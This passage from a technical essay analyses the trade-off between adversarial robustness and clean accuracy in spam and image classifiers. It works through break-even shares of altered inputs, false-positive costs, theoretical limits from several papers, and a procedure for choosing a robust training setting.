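| Free-range, C_f = 0.1 | 0.814 | 0.727 | 42% |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.3 | 0.760 | 0.732 | 56% |
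| Free-range, C_f = 0.5 | 0.684 | 0.617 | Never |

When there is no attack, the restrained machine loses no accuracy up to C_ξ = 0.3, but it loses 1.6 points at 0.5 and 4.9 points at 0.9. Zhou and colleagues write that it loses nothing in this case, which is true only for the lower values of C_ξ.

A setting can beat the ordinary SVM and still be worse than another setting. The machine with C_ξ = 0.5 beats the ordinary SVM once attackers alter 12% of the spam, but the one with C_ξ = 0.3 is better than both until they alter 38%. At this attack strength, C_ξ = 0.9 is worse than 0.5 both with and without the attack, so the designer can discard it without estimating q.

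The break-even point also depends on the attack strength. For C_ξ = 0.5, it is 20% at strength 0.3 and 11% at strength 0.7. For the free-range machine with C_f = 0.3, the break-even point is 51% at strength 0.7, but at strength 0.3 the machine is worse than the ordinary SVM with or without the attack.

### How false positives change the answer

These break-even points treat both kinds of error as equally bad. Zhou and colleagues report only overall accuracy, but their results at full strength allow an estimate of the false-positive rate. At that strength a machine flags the same share p of spam and legitimate pages, so its accuracy is 0.606p + 0.394(1 − p). The ordinary SVM scored 0.428 and the restrained machine with C_ξ = 0.5 scored 0.454, which give p of about 16% and 28% respectively.

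The accuracy lost to robustness therefore comes mostly from blocking legitimate pages. On unaltered data, the restrained machine misses about half as much spam as the ordinary SVM but blocks three-quarters more legitimate pages. If blocking a legitimate page is twice as bad as missing a spam page, the break-even share rises from 12% to about 50%. If it is three times as bad, the share rises to about 87%, and beyond about 3.3 times the restrained machine is never the better choice. A designer who weighted errors this way would also raise both machines' thresholds, which could change the comparison again.

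### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

Some trade-offs come from the data, and no training method can remove them. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature points to the correct class 95% of the time, and an attacker can't change it enough to matter. Each weak feature is normally distributed with a mean only slightly above or below zero, depending on the class.

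The average of 10,000 weak features with means of ±0.03 has a standard deviation of 0.01 and identifies the class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who moves each feature by 0.06 toward the other class makes the average wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in this example, a classifier with a clean accuracy of 1 − δ has an accuracy of at most 19δ under attack. A clean accuracy of 96% allows at most 76% under attack, and 99% allows at most 19%. To exceed 95% on clean data, the classifier has to follow the weak features in some of the cases where they contradict the strong one. The attack creates such contradictions by making the weak features point to the wrong class. More data doesn't help, because the limit applies even to a designer who knows the distributions exactly.

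Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, find that the balance between the classes matters too. They study two normal distributions with means at −μ and μ, and an attacker who can move any input, innocent or malicious, by up to ε. With one feature, a standard deviation of 1 and a malicious share of π, the best threshold under attack is

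t = ln((1 − π)/π) / (2(μ − ε))

When the classes are equally common, the logarithm is zero, so the best threshold is 0 for every ε below μ and there is no trade-off. The example at the start of this section also has equally common classes, but it has a trade-off because only the malicious inputs move.

When the classes are unequal in size, there is again a trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. If 20% of inputs are malicious, μ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the best threshold rises from 0.69 without an attack to 1.39 with one. The higher threshold lowers clean accuracy from 0.888 to 0.863 and raises accuracy under attack from 0.792 to 0.814. Dobriban and colleagues prove that in this setting no classifier, however complex, beats a simple threshold on both measures.

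The robust classifier catches only 35% of unaltered malicious inputs, down from 62%, because its training also protects the far more numerous innocent inputs from an attack that fraudsters have no reason to make. If the attacker could alter only malicious inputs, the best threshold would instead fall slightly, to 0.67. When malicious inputs make up less than about 18% of the total, the threshold rises even under this assumption, as long as both types of error count equally. A designer should therefore keep innocent inputs fixed during training and weight each type of error by the harm it actually does.

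*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies models that learn a new classification task from a few labelled examples in their input. It proves that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy remains even with unlimited training tasks and examples.

*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) allows curved boundaries and shows that the total extra error under attack is always between ½(E + B) and E + B. Here E is the extra error on unaltered inputs, compared with the best possible classifier, and B is the probability that an input lies close enough to the boundary for an attacker to push it across. A smoother boundary lowers B because fewer inputs lie near it, but it raises E if the true boundary has fine detail.

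They then set an upper limit on E and calculate how robust a classifier can be within it. When the limit is very low, raising it slightly doesn't help. In a middle range, each increase allows more robustness, and beyond that range further increases add none. The loss of robustness from insisting on the best clean accuracy can be modest. In one of their examples, it multiplies the extra error under attack by about n^(1/24), where n is the number of training inputs. Ignoring constants, that is a factor of 1.8 for a million inputs.

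*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It attributes an earlier impossibility result to a restriction to linear classifiers, and shows that flexible classifiers lose at most an amount proportional to √ε in geometric accuracy, which concerns how closely the decision boundary matches the ideal one. Making the attack a hundred times smaller therefore makes the limit on this loss ten times smaller. This is compatible with the result from Tsipras and colleagues, whose attacker changes each feature only slightly, but changes thousands of them, which together more than cancels the difference between the classes.

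### When robust training is free or even helps

Robust training can also improve clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues trained image classifiers on datasets of different sizes and found that adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered images when there were few training examples, especially with handwritten digits. As the training set grew, the benefit shrank and adversarial training eventually reduced accuracy. With little data, an ordinary classifier learns chance patterns, and training on altered inputs discourages it from relying on them. This could also explain why Globerson and Roweis's deletion-resistant classifier beat an ordinary SVM on unaltered mail after training on 50 emails.

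With about 230 training emails from Spambase, Zhou and colleagues' free-range machine with C_f = 0.3 was 88.0% accurate on unaltered mail, against 88.1% for the ordinary SVM, and nine points more accurate than the SVM at attack strength 0.5. On web spam, with about 15 times as many training examples, the same setting lost 11 points of accuracy on unaltered data. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to greater overlap between the classes in web spam, so sample size may not be the main reason.

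Too little data can also cause a loss of accuracy. Meyers and colleagues cite Raghunathan and colleagues' explanation that the trade-off is an artefact of imperfect sampling. The proofs above show that this can't always be true, but a designer can check whether it applies by training an ordinary and a robust classifier on a quarter, a half and all of the data, and comparing their clean accuracy each time. If the gap narrows as the data grows, collecting more should help. If it stays the same or widens, as it did for Tsipras and colleagues, the robust classifier probably doesn't use some features that are useful but easy to alter.

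The loss function can also be at fault. Training minimises a substitute for the number of errors, such as the hinge loss. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, explains that no convex loss guarantees the fewest errors under attack for every distribution. In the standard counterexample, both classes are spread evenly over the same ball of radius ε, so the best classifier gives one answer everywhere and is right half the time. A classifier that gives the opposite answer only at the centre can have a loss arbitrarily close to the minimum, yet an attacker can make it wrong on every input, because every input is within reach of the centre. Frank calls this example fairly atypical. For data with a smooth distribution, convex losses work as long as there is essentially only one best classifier under attack. The loss function is therefore worth suspecting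 only after the designer has ruled out the data and the attack model.

### Ways to lose less accuracy

In the web-spam results, the most effective way to limit the accuracy lost to robustness was to assume a more realistic attacker. At attack strength 0.7, the restrained machine with C_ξ = 0.5 and the free-range machine with C_f = 0.3 were almost equally accurate, at 0.641 and 0.643. On unaltered pages, the restrained machine was 9.5 percentage points more accurate. Training the free-range machine to resist changes that the test attacker never made had lowered its accuracy. The restrained machine's advantage disappears if real attackers do make those changes, so the restrictions on the assumed attacker should come from the cost table.

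Another remedy is to mix altered and unaltered inputs in training. If a share λ of the malicious training inputs are altered, training minimises (1 − λ) times their clean loss plus λ times their loss under attack. The break-even calculation uses the same weights with q in place of λ, so the estimated q is the natural choice for λ.

Tsipras and colleagues tested an even mixture on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attack could change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255.

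| Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| All unaltered | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| Half altered | 84.7% | 37.6% |
| All altered | 79.6% | 41.9% |

The even mixture beats ordinary training if attackers alter more than 17% of images, and altering all the training images beats the mixture only if attackers alter more than 54%. Mixing here involves a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness, whereas adding clean images improved both in Arce and colleagues' test on handwritten digits. The assumed attack strength matters as much as the mixture. When Tsipras and colleagues altered all the training images, but by at most 2 steps per pixel, clean accuracy was 89.6%.

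A designer who doesn't know the attack strength can train on a distribution of attackers that includes some who do nothing. In the two-word example, this kept accuracy at 0.85 with or without the attack. Including attackers who do nothing is essential. Arce and colleagues also trained a second neural network to generate the attacks. A digit classifier trained only on those attacks was 59% accurate on clean images and 47% accurate under a strong gradient attack. When half the training images were left clean, it was 96% accurate on clean images and 60% accurate under the gradient attack.

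The three remedies work together. The cost table limits what each simulated attacker can do, the distribution accounts for uncertainty about attack strength, and q sets how many inputs stay unaltered. A simpler option for linear classifiers is to use only the few features most strongly related to the answer. Tsipras and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on pixels chosen this way to tell handwritten 5s from 7s, and it was more robust than one trained adversarially on all the pixels.

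### A procedure for choosing

Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from a strength that domain experts consider plausible and increasing it until performance is about to deteriorate. On web spam, this rule gives two answers. Clean accuracy starts to drop noticeably after C_ξ = 0.3, but accuracy at strength 0.5 doesn't drop until after 0.7. The designer has to decide how much each condition counts:

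1. List the plausible attackers, including those who change nothing, and use the cost table to set how far each can go.
2. Estimate what share of malicious inputs comes from each.
3. Train a classifier for each of several assumed strengths, starting from zero.
4. Set a limit on false positives, and use held-out innocent inputs to adjust every classifier's threshold to that limit.
5. Attack each classifier at each actual strength, and plot the results against assumed and actual strength.
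6. Discard any classifier that another one matches or beats at every strength, then choose the one with the best weighted average.
7. Repeat the choice with different shares, and again whenever new evidence about attackers arrives.

The false-positive limit can fix the threshold regardless of the assumed attack strength. In the one-feature example, a limit of 1% puts the threshold at 1.33, where the classifier catches 37% of unaltered malicious inputs and 9% of altered ones. With several features, the assumed strength still matters because it changes how much weight each feature gets.

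To illustrate the averaging with web spam, suppose attackers move half of the spam they alter 30% of the way towards a legitimate page, three-eighths of it 50% of the way and one-eighth 70%. The table gives weighted accuracy for two values of q, and false-positive rates estimated from the full-strength results.

| Machine | False positives | q = 40% | q = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 16% | 0.801 | 0.748 |
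| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.1 | 19% | 0.821 | 0.781 |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.3 | 24% | 0.831 | 0.803 |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.5 | 28% | 0.827 | 0.807 |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.7 | 34% | 0.818 | 0.800 |

The best setting changes from 0.3 to 0.5 when q passes about 55%, but the two perform similarly in this range, so a rough estimate of q is good enough. False positives are a bigger problem. With the thresholds unchanged, a designer who can accept at most 20% false positives could use only C_ξ = 0.1 or the ordinary SVM. Raising the thresholds of the other machines might make one of them the better choice, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

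Trying many assumed strengths does little harm if the held-out sample is large. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error from picking the best of N classifiers on attacked held-out data grows only with a power of log(2N). Going from 5 candidates to 20 raises that logarithm from 2.3 to 3.7. In their simulations, choosing on attacked data instead of unaltered data produced classifiers that were much more robust and only slightly less accurate. They also tested finished classifiers at 17 attack sizes and averaged the errors, which treats all 17 sizes as equally likely. A designer who knows that some sizes are more likely should give those sizes more weight.

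Revising the choice needs care because q depends on the classifier in use. Suppose a designer deploys the restrained machine with C_ξ = 0.5, many spammers stop altering their pages because it is no longer profitable, and q falls to 10%. At that share and strength 0.5, the break-even test favours the ordinary SVM, whose accuracy is 0.850 against 0.847 for the restrained machine. But if the designer switches back and spammers respond by altering 60% of their pages again, the ordinary SVM's accuracy falls to 0.744. The designer should therefore judge each classifier at the share of altered inputs expected when it is in use, and can estimate that share by working out how many attackers would still profit from evading it.
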